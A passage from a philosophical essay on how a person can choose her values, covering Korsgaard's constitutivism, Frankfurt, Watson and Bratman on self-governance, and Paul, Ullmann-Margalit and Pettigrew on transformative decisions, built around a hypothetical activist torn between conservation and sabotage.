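O'Shea suggests that a law can be Greenie's own without her having made it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff thought that a reasonable person is a law to herself because she can see what the law of nature requires without a superior's command. O'Shea adds that she should also bring her feelings and character into line with that law, since someone who resents a law she accepts is still estranged from herself. This account avoids arbitrariness, but only by relying on independent values, which Korsgaard rejects.

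### Shmagents

David Enoch, who asked subjectivists why they idealize, also asked Korsgaard and her allies why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a sceptic who accepts their account of agency. Perhaps nobody counts as an agent, and no movement counts as an action, without the aim of constituting oneself. The sceptic is happy to be a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks this aim. Similarly, a bandstand makes a terrible house, but someone who wanted a bandstand has no reason to add walls. To show that the sceptic is making a mistake, Korsgaard seems to need a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and the nature of agency can't supply it.

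The usual reply is that agency, unlike house-building, isn't optional. Luca Ferrero supports this by observing that other activities fall within agency, since we exercise our agency when we take up chess or give it up. He also observes that agency applies to itself, because someone who asks whether to be an agent is looking for reasons, which is what agents do. Even a sceptic who claims to be outside agency therefore exercises it when she asks her question.

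Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. If kidnappers forced you to play chess, you could move the pieces according to the rules without caring whether you won. An agent can also ask the question about herself, so it doesn't have to come from a shmagent.

Ferrero's reply works against a sceptic who wants a reason to start acting, because she is already acting. It works less well against someone who asks why she should be a good agent when a barely adequate agent can also act. On Korsgaard's view, people meet the standards of agency to different degrees. If nobody can avoid being an agent, Greenie will always meet those standards to some degree, but it doesn't follow that she should try to be as unified as possible.

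Some constitutivists (philosophers who derive norms from the nature of agency) close this gap by defining a reason as whatever the standards of agency favour. Asking for a reason to meet the standards would then be like asking whether a metre is a metre long. But Greenie could accept this definition and still wonder whether to be guided by such reasons, as Clarke-Doane's argument about settling what to do would lead us to expect.

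In any case, she isn't tempted to become a shmagent. Both the conservationist and the saboteur act on principles and pursue their ends efficiently, so she could accept everything Ferrero says and still not know which of them to follow.

### The Mafioso

Cohen gave Korsgaard a harder case, an idealized Mafioso who cares nothing for relieving suffering or keeping promises as such, but lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because otherwise he would lose his sense of who he is. His identity seems to obligate him just as a psychiatrist's identity obligates her.

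Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso's obligations are, in a sense, real. But she thinks he has stopped reflecting too soon. If he asked why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. He would then have to value humanity in general, and so give up being a Mafioso. He therefore has a deeper obligation to leave the role that gave him his other obligations.

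This reply depends on the argument for the value of humanity, including the doubtful move from the Mafioso's own humanity to other people's. Korsgaard also says that her argument doesn't make less fundamental obligations disappear, or show that more fundamental ones always outweigh them. So on her view, if the code requires the Mafioso to kill an informer, he has a real obligation to do it, which a deeper obligation opposes. This is awkward, because most of us would say he only believes he has an obligation to kill.

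Korsgaard might hope to exclude him more directly, by showing that bad actions make agents badly unified. She holds that someone who acts badly still acts but constitutes himself poorly, as a shoddy builder still builds a house but builds it badly. Pauer-Studer objects that people often plan evil carefully and reflectively, and may be thoroughly unified in doing so. Horne's saboteur, with her absorbing plans and strong sense of purpose, seems more unified than the present Greenie.

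Chappell defends Korsgaard by arguing that wicked people are less effective in life than in fiction, contrasting Milton's formidable Satan with Hitler, who got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept in the afternoon. This doesn't help her much, because her claim concerns what agency is, so a single well-organised villain would be a problem for it, however rare such people are.

Korsgaard also follows Plato in saying that a soul, like a city, can live under the wrong law, such as a law of honour or of obsession. The Mafioso fits this description well. But Pauer-Studer points out that this view conflicts with Korsgaard's defence of morality. An autonomous will can't adopt a bad law if it necessarily follows the categorical imperative, and if it can adopt one, autonomy alone doesn't commit anyone to morality.

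Pauer-Studer solves this by treating the categorical imperative as constitutive of *moral* agency, not of agency as such. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it, she is no longer playing chess. Likewise, a person can break moral rules and remain a moral agent, but not if she rejects morality's basic conditions altogether. This view explains bad action better than Korsgaard's does, but it allows the Mafioso to be a complete agent who has given up moral agency, and Greenie could do the same.

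### Choosing among unified selves

If the argument for the value of humanity does succeed, Greenie can reject any version of the saboteur who is willing to kill power-station workers, even one who is coherent and fully informed. Idealizing subjectivists had no secure way to exclude such a saboteur. But the conservationist, the climate scientist and the investor all respect humanity, so Greenie still has to choose among them.

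In his undergraduate essay *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, Carlsmith argues that Korsgaard can't explain how anyone makes such a choice. Morality permits him either to learn to paint or to pick his nose. If he thinks of himself as an artist, that identity gives him a reason to paint. But morality also permits him to be a professional nose-picker, so he needs a reason to be an artist instead. Practical identities were supposed to guide the choices that morality leaves open, but morality leaves the choice of an identity open too.

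Carlsmith first considers whether a person's existing identities could guide her. They sometimes do, as when an environmentalist becomes a vegan. But he imagines a young man from an atheist family who opens the Bible, is struck by a passage in Matthew and wonders whether to become a Christian. The young man already knows that, given his present identities, he values science and dislikes faith, but he is asking whether he should.

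Perhaps someone deciding who to become should choose what he would choose with full information and perfect rationality. Christopher Gowans objected that Buddhists, Christians and logical positivists disagree about what ideal conditions for knowledge are. Carlsmith thinks Korsgaard can answer this, because there is a fact about whether meditation gives insight into reality, and her view about values doesn't prevent her from relying on that fact. But facts may not be enough. Carlsmith describes a businessman who knows more about poverty than a social worker does, and is more rational, but still wonders whether to value what she values. If we say that he can't really know about poverty until it moves him, we have built a practical identity into our idea of knowledge.

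The remaining possibility is that choosing an identity makes it valuable. This fits Korsgaard's claim that our choices confer value on their objects. But a social worker thinks she chose her work because helping the poor already mattered. Stephen Darwall pointed out to Carlsmith that people also see value in lives they didn't choose. And if a bare choice can justify itself, practical identities seem unnecessary, since we could just choose among our desires.

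Carlsmith traces all these failures to what he calls the empty self. When Greenie steps back from every identity in order to choose one, nothing remains that could give her a reason to choose. Korsgaard replies that this picture artificially treats self-constitution, an ongoing activity, as if it had stopped. On her view, Greenie is never empty, because she is always acting from some identities while she revises others.

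Carlsmith accepts this as a description of how people live, but he doesn't think it helps someone who is deliberating. If Greenie keeps her love of the forests in place while she decides, it may determine what she decides. If she sets it aside, she is back to being the empty self, even if only in thought. This objection doesn't seem to hold for every choice of identity, because she can question her identities one at a time while relying on the rest. But it is serious when the identities she would rely on are the ones in conflict.

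Korsgaard's discussion of a case from Parfit shows what her theory can add. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals plans to give away the land he will inherit. He expects to become conservative as he ages, so he makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan, whatever he says later. Chappell reports Korsgaard's response that if his wife can hold him to it, he should be able to hold himself to it. He has to decide now whether his later opinions would be justified, rather than just predict them as he would a stranger's. In deciding, he unites his present self with his future one.

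This is good advice, but the nobleman needs a way to tell whether the opinions are justified. Respect for humanity may settle whether he should keep the land, if keeping it would wrong the peasants, but it wouldn't settle whether he should spend his old age on music or on astronomy. Chappell suggests that Korsgaard would treat Gauguin similarly, so that whether he may leave his family to paint in Tahiti depends on which Gauguin he correctly decides is the real one. Chappell wonders whether this argument is still Kantian or has become existentialist.

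O'Shea considers a more relaxed position on Korsgaard's behalf: morality requires some identities, forbids others and leaves people free to adopt or reject the rest. Being a student of German or a fan of hip-hop would need no deeper justification. He replies that this is far too strict about morality and far too lax about everything else, including whether people's characters are admirable or their work worthwhile. If consistency is the only remaining test, the answers to those questions will depend on whatever happened to form people's preferences.

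Unity may not always be desirable either. Chappell mentions Martha Nussbaum and Bernard Williams's view that it is sometimes rational to remain conflicted. If the forests and the workers' jobs both have a claim on Greenie, she might become more unified by ceasing to care about one of them, and be worse for it.

Carlsmith suggests that Korsgaard should give up the idea that people are free to accept or reject each of their identities. As Rachel Cohon observed, someone can try to repudiate an identity and fail. A wife who has decided that she owes her husband nothing may find that she still can't help treating his needs as reasons. If Greenie can't repudiate some of her identities in this way, she won't be empty when she deliberates. But a person may also be unable to shake off an identity that her parents drilled into her and that she would gladly lose, so being unable to lose an identity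 isn't enough to show that it represents her own point of view.

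## Self-governance without choosing a self: Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman

If there are identities that Greenie can't repudiate, perhaps she doesn't have to choose a standard at all. Harry Frankfurt thought people mostly find their standards in their own wills. But Greenie also wants things she would gladly stop wanting, so she needs to know which of her attitudes represent her own point of view. Frankfurt's answer is the desires she endorses and the things she can't help caring about. Gary Watson's answer is her values, and Michael Bratman's is her policies about what to count as a reason.

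### Wanting to want

Frankfurt set out his first answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave their drug so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, so he doesn't want the craving to move him to act. When someone wants a particular desire to move her to act, she has a *second-order volition*. Frankfurt thinks that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons.

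He compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.
- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins. He may still reason very cleverly about how to get the drug.
- The willing addict is delighted with his craving, and would try to revive it if it faded.

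The willing addict's will isn't free, because he would act on his craving whether or not he approved of it. But he does approve of it, so Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for doing so. The willing addict *identifies* with his craving, as the unwilling addict does with his desire to refrain.

### One more desire

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asked why second-order desires should have this authority. Suppose Greenie sometimes wants to blow up a power station and wants that desire not to move her. On other days, she thinks her reluctance is cowardice and wants the desire to move her. Her second-order desires now conflict too, so appealing to them has only added more competing desires. She might not care which of them prevails, and would then be a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire would raise the same question. This regress resembles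 the regress of procedures, except that here we are looking for an attitude that is Greenie's own rather than the right way to improve her.

Frankfurt saw that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever. He said that a person can end it by identifying *decisively* with a first-order desire, so that no question about higher orders remains. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it just means refusing to form desires of a higher order. If it means something more, then the commitment itself explains which desires are the person's own, and the hierarchy is unnecessary. He also thought that people usually ask which course of action is worth taking before they ask which desire should move them. For example, a woman deciding whether to report a polluted river would usually think about the river before her own desires.

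Frankfurt took up this criticism in a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). He compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. Someone could check her arithmetic forever, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. The cases differ because a sum has a right answer whatever anyone thinks, while Greenie's confidence may only be a correct prediction that she won't change her mind. But Frankfurt wanted to know whether a desire is hers, not whether it is good, and a settled expectation that she won't change her mind does seem relevant to that.

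Frankfurt came to rely more on *wholeheartedness*, in which a person's will is undivided and she is satisfied with it. She is satisfied, in this sense, if she has no tendency to change her condition. This ends the regress because the absence of a tendency isn't a further attitude she would have to endorse. Peeters agrees that Frankfurt's later proposals stop the regress but argues that they don't give sufficient grounds for personhood.

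A person who has given up can be satisfied in this way. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, says that people can accept their motives in "weary resignation" as well as with approval, and that either makes the motives their own. On this view, if the unwilling addict stops minding his craving after twenty years of failure, he now seems to identify with it. But it would be odd to conclude that the craving represents his own point of view because it has worn him out.

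### What a person can't help caring about

Greenie can't simply decide to be wholehearted. Frankfurt held that nobody can end ambivalence by an act of will. In his later work he looked for a person's standard in what she cares about. You may want to flick away a crumb without caring about doing so, since you wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. If you care about something, you want to go on wanting it, and you try to revive the desire if it fades. Love is a form of caring that isn't under a person's immediate control, and Frankfurt thinks it supplies her final ends. Children, for example, are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love isn't usually a response to noticing how valuable the children are.

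Frankfurt argues that nobody could choose what to care about from a neutral position:

1. Something is important only if it makes a difference.
2. Some differences are trivial, so it must make an important difference.
3. To recognise an important difference, a person already needs some way of telling what is important.
4. This way of telling can't rest on a judgment that something is important in itself, or the same question would arise again. It has to rest on what she already cares about.

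Like Taylor, Frankfurt concludes that Greenie couldn't begin if she set aside all her convictions. She first has to find out what she cares about, which is a question of fact.

The fourth step needs more support than Frankfurt gives it. A realist can agree that explanations of importance must end somewhere, and say that they end with things that just are important, such as a child's pain. But the argument is still a problem for anyone who hopes to start from nothing. Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, describes a "normative fetishist", whose only aim is to do whatever she has sufficient reason to do. When her wife is drowning, she has to infer from a principle that this is a reason to jump in, much as someone who can't see which of two lines is longer has to measure them. If Greenie set aside all her ideals to choose among them fairly, she would be in much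 the same position.

According to Frankfurt, what a person cares about also limits what she can do. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but says we would still think anyone who had it was crazy. Something would be wrong even with a man who weighed the two carefully and decided to spare the world. Destroying it is *unthinkable* for the rest of us, because we couldn't bring ourselves to do it. Frankfurt calls limits of this kind *volitional necessities*. He thinks they give people a basis for deliberation, and that someone for whom every option was open would have none.

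They also allow people to be wrong about themselves. Greenie might conclude that she ought to blow up the power station, carry the explosives to the fence and find that she can't go through with it. On Frankfurt's view, she may have discovered that her will was never what she thought it was. Her standard is objective in the sense that she can't change it just by deciding to, although it exists only in her.

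But she may just have lost her nerve. The unwilling addict can't help what he does either, but his craving isn't his standard. Frankfurt says that caring is self-affirming, so we could ask how Greenie feels about her inability. If she would be horrified to find herself able to light the fuse, the limit is hers. If she would welcome the courage, it probably isn't. If she would feel both, her will is still divided.

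Wholeheartedness doesn't tell her how to resolve this. Van Gils (2019), in *On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation*, points out that Juliet could unify herself by putting either Romeo or the Capulets first. Frankfurt advised people who can't overcome such conflicts to keep their sense of humour. Van Gils thinks they can also look for ways of acting that express both sides of themselves. Greenie, for example, might chain herself to bulldozers but refuse to hurt anyone, without ever deciding whether the forests or the workers matter more.

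### Values as a standpoint

Watson himself proposes that a person's values make up her standpoint. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, yet see nothing good about doing so, not even a small good that her love for the child outweighs. Watson identifies someone's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. She acts freely to the extent that these values move her.

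Watson thinks Greenie's values have authority because Greenie can't step outside all of them at once, and can reject some only from the standpoint of others. Their authority doesn't come from belonging to a higher order. Watson can also explain why a pianist's faint wish to care more about money shouldn't change her life. The wish is a desire about her desires, but she doesn't think a wealthier life would be better.

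Frankfurt objects that judging something valuable doesn't settle whether to care about it. Greenie may believe that surgeons do more good than conservationists and still reasonably take no interest in surgery, because it has no place in her life. Watson could answer that he means judgments about what *she* should do in her circumstances, not about which careers are most valuable in general. This seems a fair reply, but such judgments often don't settle which of several lives she should choose. Watson accepts that a person's standpoint may be incomplete or contain conflicts she can't resolve. He suspects that someone split deeply enough to have two standpoints really has none.

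### Policies about reasons

Bratman starts from the fact that people make plans. If Greenie decides in January to begin a course in the autumn, she has to find the money, and she can no longer take a summer job that runs until Christmas. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman explains that plans pose such problems, rule out some solutions and help people organize their lives. In a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram adds that someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

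Some plans are general policies, and Bratman calls policies about deliberation itself *self-governing policies*. A man with a quick temper, for example, might have a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge. Bratman thinks such policies represent where a person stands because they link her earlier and later thoughts and actions. She forms a policy in spring, remembers it in autumn and acts on it. On views descended from Locke's, links like these are part of what makes her the same person over time. On Bratman's view, a policy gets its authority from this role, not from ranking above other desires. Following Frankfurt, he also requires that she be satisfied with the policy, by which he means roughly that none of her other policies undermines it.

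A person can adopt such a policy where her judgments of value leave the matter open. Suppose Greenie rates a conservation job at 8 for the forests and 3 for time with her family, and a job in climate science at 5 and 7. She thinks the forests deserve between 40 and 70 per cent of the weight, but can't be more exact. If she gives them 50 per cent, climate science wins by 6 to 5.5. At 60 per cent, conservation wins by 6 to 5.8. If she adopts a policy of giving the forests 60 per cent, she settles which job to take and also has a guide to where to live and whether to work at weekends.

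In one sense, she has chosen a standard. Before she had the policy, she could have taken either job without error. If she now takes the climate job while still holding the policy, she fails by her own standard. This counts against the third premise of the general argument, which says that a standard she already accepts will settle the matter. Her values ruled out giving the forests only a tenth of the weight, but they didn't settle the matter. Still, her choice was limited. She made an existing standard more precise, and she had no more reason to settle on 60 per cent than Chang's philosophy student had to commit to excitement.

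Bratman has more to say than Chang about why Greenie shouldn't change her mind the next day. He relies on norms of planning, including a norm of stability, and defends these norms by connecting them with the conditions of self-governance. He doesn't think that people can create a reason for doing something just by deciding to do it. If Greenie switched between 50 and 60 per cent every week, each week's decisions might make sense, but she would never finish her training and could hardly claim to be running her life. Someone who didn't care about running her life over time could accept all this and go on switching.

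### A dutiful wife and a fanatic

Suppose Anna's parents brought her up to believe that a wife should obey her husband. She wants to obey, is glad that she wants to, and has no inclination to change. In her calmest and most honest moments, she describes obedience as part of a good life. Her settled policy is to give her husband's career great weight and her own almost none. On all three accounts, she seems to govern herself.

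Frankfurt would accept this result. He thinks what matters is how a person now defines and manages herself, not how she came to be that way. Watson distinguishes values from desires that rest only on upbringing, such as an aversion to divorce in someone who sees no justification for staying married. But Anna does see a justification. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might pass Frankfurt's test, and admits that indoctrination is a problem for his own theory too. Bratman's theory as it stands has no obvious way to exclude Anna either, since her policies may organize her life better than most people's.

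Any condition about how people acquire their attitudes would have to allow for Greenie, who may love forests because her parents took her camping every summer. Nobody thinks this makes her love less her own. If Anna's upbringing was worse, that is probably because it left her unable to see what could be said against obedience. This points towards the view in Knutzen's *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020) that autonomy is centrally a matter of responding to genuine reasons and values. On this view, Anna isn't autonomous if she can't recognise her own talents and wishes as reasons. Subjectivists can't say this so easily, because they don't think there are reasons for her to recognise independently of her attitudes. Anyone who says it also has to explain how Anna differs from people who govern themselves but are wrong about what matters.

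Buss's account of personal ideals helps explain why Anna might never notice the problem. Buss says that people usually take on an ideal without noticing, and that it then affects which facts they see as reasons. If Anna has the ideal of being a good wife, she will see her husband's bad mood as requiring something of her, but may not see her own tiredness as a reason for anything. So she can't test the ideal just by checking her conduct against the reasons she sees. But Buss also thinks that anyone who holds an ideal assumes it is *really* a good way to be. If so, Anna's own ideal makes it matter to her whether obedience is good, and a friend who questioned the ideal could appeal to something Anna already accepts.

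The fanatic is harder to criticize in this way. Frankfurt says that the unity of a free will is purely structural and implies nothing about what the person wants, so Horne's saboteur, at her most wholehearted, may have as much freedom as anyone can. He does criticize people who love death or suffering for its own sake, calling their wills deformed rather than mistaken. But this doesn't describe the saboteur, who enjoys being alive, loves her comrades and finds it unthinkable to let the forests burn. Watson can deny that a fanatic's cause reflects her values if she believes in it only when she is in a rage, but not if she can defend it calmly. Bratman's norm of stability, if anything, gives the fanatic a reason to carry on.

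Scanlon separates the question of what we can credit or criticise a person for from the question of what makes a desire fully her own. The saboteur's standard seems to be her own, which is partly why we would blame her if she killed someone. It is much harder to accept that Anna's standard is her own, because her parents seem to have decided it for her. But even a standard that clearly belongs to the person who holds it may be terrible. Greenie could learn exactly which of her attitudes are fully her own and still have reason to wish they were different.

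### Finding oneself or making oneself

Frankfurt once wrote that a person constitutes himself by deciding to identify with a desire. In his later lectures, he emphasized finding out what one can't help loving. In *Recommended Selves*, a paper about how recommendation algorithms affect their users, Brown (2026) asks whether authenticity involves discovering a self or creating one. Rousseau hoped to disclose his true self by examining it. Nietzsche, as Richard Rorty reads him, denied that there was a truth about the self to be found.

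Brown thinks that authenticity involves both self-creation and self-discovery. He describes a lawyer who went into law to please her parents. Perhaps she becomes frustrated and comes to want to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself doing this job. The conversation has then helped to create her desire. But if she wants a desire that will lead to a happy life, she has to know what company she likes and what challenges suit her, and she can't make those things up. Brown says it would be strange to turn oneself into someone suited to pursuits that one naturally avoids.

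This is sensible advice for the lawyer, who already wants to flourish, but it doesn't settle Greenie's question. She is unsure whether her own flourishing should come before the forests, and she could know everything about her temperament and still be unsure.

Brown also doubts that introspection is the only way to learn who one is, since other people often see us more clearly than we see ourselves. He thinks recommendation algorithms could also prompt useful questions, though at present they rely on poor evidence of what people want and rarely explain their suggestions. In one of his examples, a mother asks her brash son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. The question may save him from a serious mistake. But he has to answer it as he is now, and a few years on a cancer ward might change how much distress he can bear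 and what he thinks makes it worthwhile.

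## Decisions that change the values by which they are judged

Greenie's ideal selves were imaginary, but she could really turn into someone with different values, as the would-be oncologist could. Suppose a friend who lives with a group of radical activists invites her to join them for a year. Greenie has seen what happened to others who went, and she expects to come back a saboteur. The saboteur would be a real woman with Greenie's memories, and she would have to live with Greenie's decision.

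Decision theorists have a standard method for decisions whose results are uncertain. For each option A, Greenie lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value or *utility* of each by its probability if she takes A, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O).

She should then take an option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team with an even chance of winning. The bettor gains $105 if the team wins and loses her $100 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, so someone who wants only to maximize her expected winnings should bet.

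The formula needs a utility for every outcome. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that Greenie can't assign a utility to a life she can't imagine. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raises a different problem. Even if Greenie could assign the utilities, the year with the activists might replace the values she used to assign them.

### Lives one can't imagine

Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if it teaches someone what it is like, and she couldn't have learned this without having it. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is a small example. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes her core preferences or the kind of person she takes herself to be. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, which she thinks usually does both. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out her argument, which applied to Greenie runs roughly like this:

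1. Part of the value of an outcome for Greenie is what it would be like for her to live through it.
2. To assess this part, she has to imagine living through it.
3. She can't imagine a kind of experience she has never had.
4. The part she can't assess might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything she does know about the outcome.
5. So she can't tell which option has the higher expected utility.

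Sobel raised much the same difficulty using an imaginary adviser and a first kiss. Paul's version is more pressing because people actually have to decide whether to have children.

Many critics reject the third step for Paul's own example of becoming a parent. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger brother already has some evidence about what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could imagine parenthood by scaling up from an evening's babysitting. Paul replies that if Harman's experience was similar enough to parenthood, becoming a parent would not have been transformative for her. This reply protects the argument but leaves open how many actual decisions the argument covers. The argument seems strongest for someone blind from birth who is deciding whether to have an operation that would let her see.

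Other critics say that Greenie could know how good an experience would be without knowing what it would be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks into it has a good experience, but nobody can describe the experience. It seems rational to look. Parents and former activists could likewise tell Greenie how their lives turned out, and she could use their reports to estimate the utilities.

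Greenie would have to be careful about whose reports she used. Sarah Moss supposes that half of all women who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her chance is 50 per cent. Similarly, Greenie might learn that most people enjoyed their year with the activists, but not whether people who hate violence did.

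Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which Mathony and Messerli (2022) found that people predict their feelings no worse when an outcome is transformative than when it is familiar. This counts against the idea that feelings about transformative outcomes are especially hard to predict, though people might be equally bad at predicting both. Zimmerman and Ullman modelled how people judge unfamiliar things by comparing them with the nearest things they know, such as a yellow grape with a green one. The method works for grapes, but Greenie may know of nothing that similar to a year among saboteurs.

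Paul responds to the mystery box by saying that a person who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing *authentically*. In the decisions that interest her, people want to choose a future because they have imagined living it and value what they imagined. She also cares how people deliberate, not just whether they end up with the best option. A couple who started trying for a baby because it rained on somebody's birthday might maximize their expected utility, but few of us would think they had reasoned well.

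This seems right about the couple, but the demand for authenticity is too strong. If a trusted friend who knows Greenie well says she would be miserable with the activists, Greenie can act on this advice and still be acting on what she herself cares about, because she wants to avoid misery.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks these choices can still be rational, because Greenie can know in advance whether she values discovering new experiences and preferences, whatever they turn out to be. If she does, she can rationally go in order to discover who she'll become. If she would rather not find out, she can rationally stay at home. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of *revelation*.

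Villiger reports three objections that have left this proposal with few supporters. First, if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh everything else about it, as Paul argues, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, if the value of discovery lies in how it feels to discover something, Greenie can't know it beforehand, and if it lies in having a wider range of experience, what the experience is like might outweigh it. Third, the value of discovery doesn't help Greenie choose between the activists and, say, a year in a monastery, because she would discover something either way.

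Some people go wrong by choosing according to how an experience will feel. *Choosing to be changed* describes Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in Syria during the war. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, so she has a good reason to go that doesn't depend on how the work will feel. Similarly, someone who misses a football match to comfort a bereaved friend does so because that is what a good friend does, and he needn't imagine and compare the two evenings.

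Other people may also be entitled to a better reason than curiosity. If a man asks his wife why she married him, "to find out what it would be like" is a poor answer, and it would be a worse answer to a child who asked why she was born. Paul allows that people can have other kinds of reasons, and Elizabeth Barnes gives the example of a queen who needs an heir. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much weight revelation should get, and it should surely get little when others could be hurt. If Greenie joined the activists just to see who she would become, she would be treating the power-station workers' lives as part of an experiment on herself.

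Julia can rely on her practical identity because it favors one option. *Choosing to be changed* accepts that some people are torn, for example between family life and solitary travel, and suggests that they may use revelation to break the tie. Greenie is similarly torn between the forests and the workers.

Julia's identity might also change in Syria, so that she no longer values what took her there. The paper asks why this should matter to her now, if she mainly wants to realise her present values and isn't much concerned with how the experience will feel. That attitude is reasonable for a few months abroad, but harder to defend when someone else's whole life is at stake and the person Julia becomes may live with the consequences for thirty years.

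### Decisions too big to calculate

Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. Picking a box of cereal is too small a decision for the theory. It works for a medium-sized decision, such as writing the week's shopping list, because the shopper has fairly stable tastes, knows roughly what things cost, and can weigh one item against another.

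A big decision changes the values a person uses to judge her options. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021) explains that Ullmann-Margalit calls a person's beliefs, desires and other resources for deciding her *rationality base*. Suppose someone could acquire the tastes and habits of a friend from a different culture. She can't settle whether to do this by consulting her present tastes, as she would when shopping, because she would lose them. Ullmann-Margalit says that a person *opts* when she knowingly makes a decision that will irrevocably change her rationality base. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that anyone can opt rationally, but hopes that people can at least do it reasonably.

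Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. In the end he had a child, became boring and was happy. He had preferred not to have the preferences of a boring parent, but once he had them, he seems to have approved of them. She asks how we could assess whether he opted correctly: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

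This problem would remain even if Paul's were solved. Greenie might have spent so long with her friend that she knew exactly what a saboteur's life was like and could predict she would come to love it. She would still have to decide whether to judge that life by her present values or by those she would have as a saboteur.

Standard decision theory offers one possible answer, but it gives the present self complete authority. An agent acts on her current preferences, which can include preferences about what sort of person to be, and she treats a change in her values as one more consequence of her choice. The man who feared becoming boring could have stayed childless on these grounds. The theory would also allow a boy of twelve to decide the course of his adult life according to what he wants at twelve.

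People often seem to make big decisions without much calculation. A note in *Big Decisions* describes how the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth, deciding whether to move to another university, got halfway through a list of pros and cons, saw that it wasn't "coming out right" and looked for more pluses for the other side. Another note quotes a Piet Hein poem that recommends tossing a coin, because while it is in the air you suddenly know what you are hoping for. Both methods may reveal what a person already wants. That helps someone who has lost track of her wishes, but present wishes are only part of what Greenie must consider. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing such a choice even have preferences to decide with. If they don't, tossing the coin may create a hope that the person didn't have before.

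### Averaging one's selves

Richard Pettigrew spent a long time wondering whether to adopt a child. His present values might favor remaining childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favor adopting. He concluded that he should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values rather than as a single unified person. Like a committee, the collective needs a way to reach decisions.

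Pettigrew (2019) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that a person should take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves, and combine it with her present estimates of the probabilities. Leaving past selves aside, suppose Greenie gives her two options these values.

| Option | Value to the present Greenie | Value to the converted Greenie |
|---|---|---|
| Staying as she is | 10 | 10 |
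| Joining and converting | 4 | 12 |

The present Greenie would rather stay, and the converted Greenie would be glad she had joined. Let *w* be the weight on the present self, so that the converted self gets 1 − *w*. Staying scores 10 whatever the weights. Converting scores

4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 8*w*.

Converting scores more than 10 only if the present self's weight, *w*, is less than 0.25. If the two selves count equally, converting scores 8, so Greenie should stay at home. If *w* is 0.2, it scores 10.4, so she should go.

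She may not be sure that the year would convert her. If it didn't, she would come home with her old values, by which the year would be worth only 4. With *w* at 0.2 and a 90 per cent chance of conversion, joining has an expected value of 0.9 × 10.4 + 0.1 × 4, or 9.76, so she should now stay. Pettigrew thinks people can estimate such chances by finding out how others' values have changed after similar experiences.

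This is an answer to Ullmann-Margalit, because Greenie doesn't have to hand the decision over entirely to either self. It also gives decision theorists a way around the second premise of the general argument, since Greenie would judge her options by a standard drawn from both her present values and the saboteur's. But the answer depends completely on *w*, and Greenie needs some basis for setting it.

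### Setting the weights

Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to how much weight each self should get, including whether selves nearer to the present one should count for more. If nearness means similarity of values, giving nearer selves more weight would favour Greenie staying at home, since the saboteur's values are very different from hers. But we found no agreed way to measure how close an ideal self is to the actual one, and comparing real selves is no easier. A rule that favoured similar selves would also make it harder to justify the changes that a badly brought-up person most needs.

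Greenie could ask her selves to set the weights. Suppose the present Greenie thinks she should have 90 per cent of the weight, and the saboteur thinks the present Greenie should have 10 per cent. If we average these figures equally, *w* is 0.5, but then we have already decided that the two opinions deserve equal weight. An unequal average would need another set of weights.

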